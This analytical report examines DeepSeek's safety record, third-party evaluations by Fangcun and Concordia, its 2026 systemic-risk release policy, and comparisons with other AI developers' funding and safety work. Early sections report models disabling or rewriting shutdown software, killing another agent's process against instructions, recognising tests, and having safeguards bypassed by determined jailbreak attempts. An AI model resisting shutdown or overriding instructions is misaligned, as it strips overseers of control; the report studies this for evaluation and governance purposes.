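In October Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published results from 34 evaluations of how a newer version of V4.1 Flash behaved as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model did better than earlier V4 models on several of them, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another long task, it stopped another agent's program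 to free up memory, although its instructions told it not to interfere.

The drop from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model usually follows a clear order about shutdown and that the danger arises when nobody has given one. Fangcun warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. The group took no money or free computing from DeepSeek and used only the public API. The results therefore do not show how much safety work DeepSeek was willing to pay for, though the improvement over earlier versions suggests that its developers had worked on these behaviours.

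DeepSeek did pay for the next evaluation, which appeared on 26 November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. This is fully a third-party evaluation, and the first frontier safety work that DeepSeek is known to have paid for and allowed the public to see. A paid evaluator may still hope for repeat business, but Concordia published several unflattering findings.

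Concordia tested the August model for help with cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. The August model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests, and Concordia judged that it might make certain laboratory work easier for people with little knowledge.

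Concordia was more worried about the safeguards. Determined attempts to bypass them lowered the model's safety scores by 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters on DeepSeek's own service recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, with the largest gain in biology. In the shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without the filters and in 12 percent with them. Fangcun's figure was 39 percent, but for a different model. Concordia also saw frequent signs that the model recognised the shutdown tests as tests, so neither group's figure is a reliable estimate of the rate in everyday use.

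People who download the weights do not get DeepSeek's filters, so the worse set of numbers applies to them. By 26 November, the public had been using V4 Pro for fifteen weeks, so DeepSeek could not use Concordia's findings to decide whether to launch it, though they could influence the company's next model.

### The December policy

A week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek says it will test what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how well its safeguards work. It says it needs the behaviour tests because a model's ability to deceive people and its inclination to do so are different problems.

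The policy requires one approval for offering a model through DeepSeek's own web and API service and another for releasing its weights. For open weights, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that it makes this comparison separately for each risk area. A model with middling overall scores can therefore fall into the top tier because of its hacking ability.

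| Tier | Capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, reduce the risks, and get approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Keep the weights private unless the analysis shows a sufficient, documented margin below the red line, and get the committee's approval |

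DeepSeek must test every model it plans to open as outsiders will run it, without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when needed. DeepSeek also requires safety evaluators to be independent of release managers.

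This is a substantial change for a company whose founder ruled out closed models in 2024. DeepSeek now accepts in writing that it might have to withhold its best weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls the policy China's first frontier risk policy tailored to open weights. The company also promised that future model cards will name the risks it evaluated and explain why it decided to publish.

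The same article criticizes DeepSeek for relying on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and for not promising to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. Outsiders could therefore see that the committee had approved a model, but not check whether the margin was large enough. Most of the committee's members also work for DeepSeek, whose products they would have to delay.

The comparison with other open models creates another weakness. Suppose danger in one risk area is scored from 0 to 100, the red line is at 80, and the strongest open model is at 60. A DeepSeek model at 59 is in L1. If a rival then releases weights at 82, DeepSeek's next model could reach 81, past the red line, and still be in L1, where the extra red-line analysis does not apply. The normal safety assessment might catch this, but the tier would not. DeepSeek could reply that a model adds little danger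 when people can already download a more dangerous one. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer argued this way, each could justify a dangerous release by pointing to another developer's weights.

The policy would have made little difference to V4 Pro. Concordia found it below the best open model in every area it tested, so by that measure it would be L1 in all of them and DeepSeek could release it without the committee's approval. DeepSeek has not yet shown what it will do when the policy would restrict a release.

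### The order of events

| Date | Money and expansion | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | High-Flyer pays for DeepSeek | Outsiders report weak safeguards in R1 |
| 1 September 2025 | | Notice on training data, hallucination and abuse |
| 17 September 2025 | | Safety tests in the Nature version of the R1 paper |
| 30 September 2025 | | CAISI publishes its evaluation |
| April 2026 | | V4 preview, with no known frontier test results |
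| June 2026 | About 50 billion yuan raised; plan to double every department | |
| 8 September 2026 | About 150 engineering posts | |
| October 2026 | About 105.5 billion yuan raised | Fangcun publishes its tests |
| 26 November 2026 | | Concordia publishes the evaluation DeepSeek commissioned |
| 3 December 2026 | | Risk policy |

DeepSeek's three clearest safety steps are the Nature material, the commissioned evaluation and the policy. Only the evaluation and the policy came after the investment, and only they deal mainly with frontier safety.

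### What else could explain the change

DeepSeek's documents show the influence of European regulation. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a guide to showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable general-purpose models should keep assessing and reducing "systemic risks", the term DeepSeek adopted, and should use independent outside evaluators. The risks it singles out are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. DeepSeek's list is the same except that it omits radiological and nuclear harm. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of such models in August 2026, shortly before DeepSeek's evaluation and policy appeared.

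DeepSeek did not sign the code in 2025, and similar wording does not prove that it was trying to comply, since it might have borrowed a convenient template. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek's red-line categories refer to a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Concordia helped write the standard as well as run the test.

Chinese rules probably influenced the form of the committee. National rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, cover AI and require such committees to have a chair and at least seven members, which is also DeepSeek's minimum. If DeepSeek created the committee to comply, it did so three years late, so something else must have made it urgent. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how R1's success gave China's leaders new confidence and how they promised new and better AI laws.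 DeepSeek had become a national symbol and could expect closer attention than it had received as an unknown start-up in 2024.

In the policy, DeepSeek attributes the change to a jump in model capabilities and a growing body of research suggesting that frontier models may have the potential to cause systemic harm. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that independent evaluators found a large jump in V4 Flash's ability to act as an agent between the April preview and the later version. A model that can run software for hours creates risks that a chatbot does not, as Fangcun's test with the other agent's program shows. But DeepSeek published no frontier tests in 2025, when R1 had already come close to o1 in reasoning. Greater capability may therefore have been necessary for the change in 2026, but it was not enough to prompt such tests a year earlier.

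The influence of public criticism is harder to date. If the December policy was a response to CAISI's report, it was a slow one, coming fourteen months later. Fangcun's report came four weeks before Concordia's, whose tests were so extensive that they had probably already begun. Criticism from outside China also tended to mix safety with national rivalry, which made it easy for DeepSeek to dismiss. The Nature reviewers had more influence because DeepSeek wanted its paper published.

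Investors might have had similar influence. A company with nearly 30 new shareholders, some of them state-owned, has more to lose from a scandal than one that answers only to its founder. Several of the investors sell phones, cars or telephone services that could use DeepSeek's models. But ChinaTalk found that no investor raised the dangers of AGI in the long meeting before the first round, and the voting arrangements gave most of them little power to demand safety work. Investors who want to sell their shares may eventually press for a stock market listing, which Zhipu and MiniMax already had. A listed company must describe its risks to the public, and a written safety policy and an independent evaluation would help it do so. This is a plausible motive for safety work, but there is no direct evidence for it.

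Money itself has the timing on its side and little else. The weight a in the budget model, the share of extra money that goes to safety, gives a rough measure of its effect. Neither DeepSeek nor Concordia has published the cost of the new work. If the evaluation, the policy and the staff behind them cost 50 million yuan, which is a generous guess, then

a = 50 million ÷ 155.5 billion = 0.03 percent.

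DeepSeek has probably not yet spent most of the money, so this figure is too low. If it had spent only a tenth, a, the share going to safety, would be 0.3 percent. At that rate, High-Flyer's best year of fees before R1 would have funded only about 3 million yuan of safety work. That would still have paid for a few published tests and a written policy, though a defender of the thin-margin explanation could say that so small a sum is why so little appeared before R1. But a developer that spends only 0.3 percent on safety gives it too low a priority, whatever its budget.

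The new money could still have mattered by paying for staff. Before R1, the few people who built the models would also have had to run the safety tests and write the policy. By late 2026, DeepSeek had legal, policy and security teams to take on some of that work. But the safety work that appeared after the investment, a commissioned test and a written rule, was cheap, and High-Flyer could have paid for it in 2024. A large safety research team or a fixed share of the new chips for safety would cost more and be much better evidence that money had been the obstacle, and DeepSeek has announced neither.

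## What do other developers show about money and safety, and how much can one case prove?

Both explanations apply to developers in general, and DeepSeek is only one developer. Other start-ups and independent labs make the best comparison. Google, Meta and Alibaba can pay for AI out of their other businesses, so thin margins on models hurt them much less.

### What the two scorecards measure

Two public scorecards cover some of these companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators across six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Overall scores range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before DeepSeek could have spent any outside money, so DeepSeek's grade describes the company under High-Flyer's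 funding.

The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on severe AI risks, and some indicators reflect its politics. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so a difference of a few tenths between two companies means little.

The other scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers disclosure. It checked 13 companies against 100 questions on matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and use of the model, and gave a point for each adequate answer. The average score was 41. The index reveals little about safety itself, because a company could in principle score 100 and release a dangerous model. It is useful here because answering many of the questions costs almost nothing.

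### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI built large safety teams while losing a great deal of money. CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. According to The Information, Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was about minus 94 percent, so it spent about $1.94 serving customers for every dollar they paid. DeepSeek, by contrast, was making a small profit on each token.

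The Future of Life Institute counted each company's research publications on extreme risks, leaving out model cards and work on capabilities. From 2023 to the end of May 2026, Anthropic published 46, OpenAI published 28 and DeepSeek published none. In 2024 alone, Anthropic published 11 and OpenAI published 12. So a company with very poor margins can still do a lot of frontier safety work if investors cover its losses. This contradicts the literal thin-margin explanation, but not the broader version, in which the total budget matters.

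Both companies had other reasons to do this work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, so they made it a high priority from the start. A reputation for caution can also attract business customers and investors. Recent state laws, such as California's SB 53, impose some safety duties on large American developers, but they came too late to explain papers from 2023 and 2024.

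More money did not always protect safety work at other developers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion and replaced its promise to pause development unilaterally with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do.

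Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found similar retreats from safety pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this the main finding of its report on the institute's index. Some of the companies pointed to their competitors. This fits Chen's argument about developers that feel they must catch up better than it fits an explanation based on lack of money, since these companies are among the best funded in the world.

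### xAI and Mistral

xAI had plenty of money and did little safety work. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI was using up about $1 billion a month. Investors kept paying, and SpaceX bought the company in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion.

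The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in July, and the company fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and found "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Its published risk framework earned a D and did not tie failed tests to release decisions. The institute counted no research papers from xAI on extreme risks. xAI tied for last place on disclosure with Midjourney, an image-generation company, at 14 points out of 100.

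So a rich company can neglect safety even when its founder says he fears AI. This also weakens any conclusion drawn from Liang's silence about severe risks, because a founder's public statements are a poor guide to how he spends the company's money. A defender of the thin-margin explanation could reply that xAI was spending everything it had to catch up with OpenAI, but then no realistic amount of money would be enough, and better funding would not fix the problem.

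Mistral resembles DeepSeek more closely, since it is a fairly small company that releases open weights. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. The following July it came last in the safety index with a score of 0.33, and reviewers complained that its leaders played down frontier risk. Its transparency score had dropped 37 points in a year.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up with far less money than OpenAI, scored 66 for transparency, compared with OpenAI's 35. Wan and colleagues inferred from such wide differences that scores mostly reflect "the priority placed on transparency", but they did not compare the companies' budgets. They also found that companies selling mainly to businesses, such as AI21, disclosed more. Business customers may ask for such information, and their demands could then matter as much as the priorities of the company's leaders.

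### The Chinese start-ups

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot depended on investors and customers, so the thin-margin explanation should fit them best. Zhipu and MiniMax published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million yuan. MiniMax lost $465 million in 2024 on revenue of $30.5 million, although about half the loss came from accounting charges, mainly on investors' shares. Gross margins in 2024 were about 56 percent at Zhipu and 12 percent at MiniMax.

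Neither company had a small budget. Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, and MiniMax spent about $189 million. High-Flyer's estimated fees before R1 were at most 980 million yuan ($136 million) a year. DeepSeek may also have had savings, but it was probably not richer than these two start-ups, and its advantage was that it was free from pressure by investors and customers.

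Zhipu did somewhat more visible safety work than DeepSeek. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey it reported a safety centre with more than ten technical staff. It also reported risk rules for using new models inside the company, covering hacking, AI research and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). It said it kept records of internal use and checked them for abnormal behaviour.

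The safety centre works mainly on product safety, such as stopping people from bypassing refusals. Zhipu had published no safety framework, and the institute counted no research papers from it. It received a D−, scoring 0.88 against DeepSeek's 0.47. The comparison is hard to interpret because Zhipu had worse losses than DeepSeek but probably also a bigger budget.

Neither scorecard covers MiniMax or Moonshot. Moonshot reportedly held more than 10 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025. Its July 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model included red-team tests of whether the model refused harmful requests, which is mostly content safety. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepSight* that a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, came last among the models they tested for manipulation. That result doesn't show how much Moonshot spent on making the model safer.

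| Developer | Money | Extreme-risk research, 2023 to May 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gross margin of about −94% in 2024 | 46 | C+ (2.66) | 46 |
| OpenAI | Expected loss of $5 billion in 2024 | 28 | C (2.28) | 35 |
| Zhipu | Lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 | 0 | D− (0.88) | None |
| xAI | Used up about $1 billion a month in mid-2025 | 0 | F (0.65) | 14 |
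| DeepSeek | Relied on High-Flyer until June 2026 | 0 | F (0.47) | 32 |
| Mistral | Raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 | 0 | F (0.33) | 18 |
| MiniMax | Lost $465 million in 2024 | No count | None | None |
| Moonshot | Over 10 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025 | No count | None | None |

The two companies with the best safety grades have both raised enormous sums, so money may help. But xAI has too, and its grade is close to DeepSeek's.

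### What one case can refute

A single clear exception disproves a general claim. DeepSeek before R1 is an exception to the claim that a developer does little frontier safety work only if it is short of money, or equivalently, that any developer with enough money will do the work. DeepSeek could have paid for a few tests and a written policy, but it published neither.

This refutation depends on defining "thin margins" as a shortage of money from any source. Against the literal claim, Anthropic is the better exception.

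The DeepSeek case can't refute the weaker claim that thin margins make safety work less likely at other companies. In an invented example of 20 developers, ten have spare money and four of them neglect frontier safety, while the other ten are short of money and seven of them neglect it. DeepSeek would be one of the four, yet a shortage of money still raises the rate of neglect from 40 to 70 percent. Studying DeepSeek alone couldn't reveal this effect, because finding it requires a comparison with poorer companies.

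### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists who study single cases distinguish between kinds of evidence. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) set out these kinds, and David Collier's article *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) developed them. A hoop test looks for something that must be there if an explanation is true. Its absence seriously weakens the explanation, but finding it proves little. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the city where the shooting took place, but being there doesn't prove guilt. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as the suspect holding the gun just after the shooting. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but its absence does little to weaken it, because most murderers aren't caught that way.

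The thin-margin explanation fails two hoop tests at DeepSeek, meaning two conditions it must meet to remain plausible. Low prices could have caused the company's silence on frontier safety only if they came first, but DeepSeek had already been silent for ten months when the price war began. A company held back only by money should also have run the cheapest safety tests. DeepSeek published no results from any such tests, but it may have run some privately, so the second failure is less certain.

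The priorities explanation passes its hoop tests. DeepSeek found staff time for things its leaders valued, such as V2's design, and the public record shows little voluntary safety work. But passing these tests proves little, because a founder who cared about safety but thought V2 was too weak to be dangerous would have left the same record.

Nobody has found conclusive evidence that either thin margins or priorities explain the scarce safety work. Such evidence would be a 2024 budget in which DeepSeek cancelled a safety team to save money, or a message in which Liang turned down a cheap test because he considered safety unimportant. The purported 2026 transcript comes closest, but it is unverified, dates from long after R1 and contains no rejection of safety work.

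### A worked example

Bayes' rule can show how far DeepSeek's record should shift someone's opinion. All the probabilities below are invented. The reader begins with even odds between two accounts. Either DeepSeek's leaders would have done frontier safety work if they had had the money, or they gave it low priority however much money they had.

Now suppose that a willing company with DeepSeek's money would still have published nothing 20 percent of the time, perhaps because it was busy or thought its models were weak. A company that ranked safety low would have published nothing 90 percent of the time. After learning that DeepSeek published nothing, the reader should put the chance of low priority at

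(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 82 percent.

If DeepSeek was short of chips, its silence is less informative, because a willing company with money but few chips might also publish nothing. Suppose that such a company would do so 60 percent of the time. The answer falls to

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 60 percent.

A chip shortage makes the leaders' priorities harder to judge, but it does not support the thin-margin explanation, because higher prices for DeepSeek's models would not have lifted the export controls.

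Suppose there is an even chance that another Chinese developer resembles DeepSeek. If it does, the same answer applies, and if it doesn't, the reader goes back to 50 percent. For a reader convinced that DeepSeek had enough chips, the estimate for that developer is 0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 50 = 66 percent.

| Reader's view of DeepSeek's chips | Chance that a willing company publishes nothing | Low priority at DeepSeek | Low priority at another developer |
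|---|---|---|---|
| It had enough | 20% | 82% | 66% |
| Even chance of a shortage | 40% | 69% | 60% |
| It was short | 60% | 60% | 55% |

The last column shows how little one company can prove about another. Even the figures least favourable to DeepSeek's leaders raise the reader's estimate for the other developer only from 50 to 66 percent. The results are also sensitive to the guesses. If a willing company would have stayed silent only 5 percent of the time, the figure for DeepSeek itself would be 95 percent.

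### Objections to the comparison

Defenders of the thin-margin explanation can object that DeepSeek is unusual, since few AI companies have a hedge fund behind them or a founder with so little interest in revenue. This makes it much harder to generalise from the case, as the last column of the table shows, but the case can still refute the explanation because an exception doesn't have to be typical. The unusual financing makes the case useful. Harry Eckstein, an American political scientist, argued in 1975 that a theory is weakened most when it fails in the case where it was most likely to succeed. If money were the main obstacle, a company that hardly needed revenue would be a likely place to find safety work.

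However, DeepSeek's hiring and the limited outside pressure it faced also made safety work unlikely there. A different founder with the same hedge fund might have done more. That possibility supports the priorities explanation, but it also makes DeepSeek a poor guide to what other rich Chinese developers would do.

DeepSeek was also small and young. Anthropic had about 160 employees in July 2023, according to The New York Times, roughly as many as DeepSeek had when R1 came out. That year Anthropic published seven papers relevant to extreme risks and a policy on when to hold back dangerous models. But its founders already knew the field and it had raised over $1 billion, so DeepSeek could not have been expected to match it. A short policy or a small test would have been a fairer standard.

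DeepSeek's youth also became a weaker excuse over time. By July 2026 the company was three years old and had more than 300 staff, but its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute had fallen to an F, from a D in December 2025. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two grades, so the fall may not mean much, but there was no improvement. Reviewers gave DeepSeek only slight credit for the safety commitments it had signed, and one called such commitments "generic".

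A more serious objection is that publications are a poor measure of safety work. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Zhipu answered its survey and DeepSeek did not, so reviewers knew about Zhipu's internal monitoring only because Zhipu described it. The paper count also leaves out DeepSeek's release of its weights and some checkpoints saved partway through training, which outsiders can use to study how a model develops.

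If half of the companies that ran safety tests in the worked example kept the results private, the chance of public silence would rise from 20 to 60 percent for a willing company and from 90 to 95 percent for one that ranked safety low. The chance that DeepSeek ranked safety low would then be 61 percent, about the same as with a chip shortage. If Chinese companies often hide their safety tests, DeepSeek's record is therefore only mild evidence that it ranked safety low.

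But DeepSeek was also bad at sharing information that could not have embarrassed it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* mentions a user who asked on GitHub for the name of DeepSeek's web crawler and got no reply. The company may simply have put little effort into communication, so its silence on safety may not have been deliberate.

Outside tests do not depend on what a company discloses. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models, including updated versions of V3 and R1, in seven areas such as hacking, biological and chemical harm, deception and self-replication. It sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones, where red means that development or deployment should stop. No model reached red in any area, though for biological and chemical risks the lab could not rule out that most belonged in yellow. The results measure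 how dangerous DeepSeek's models are rather than how much effort it put into safety, but they show that a Chinese laboratory had the methods and staff for such tests within six months of R1's release.

The last objection is that money and priorities may act together. The budget model multiplies them, so the missing work can't be split into a share caused by each, just as a field's area can't be split into a part from its length and a part from its width. DeepSeek's record would show that it gave safety a low weight, but not that money is unimportant at a company like Zhipu, where Chen thought safety work was growing along with resources.

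The two causes also influence each other. Liang chose to sell V2 at close to cost, so DeepSeek's thin margins partly resulted from his priorities. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helped it raise the money that paid for its safety research. Separating the two effects would require comparing several developers whose leaders care equally about safety but whose budgets differ widely, or studying one developer whose budget changed while its leaders, rivals and regulators stayed the same. The eight companies in the first table allow neither comparison. DeepSeek's budget jumped in 2026, but regulators and critics were paying it more attention at the same time.
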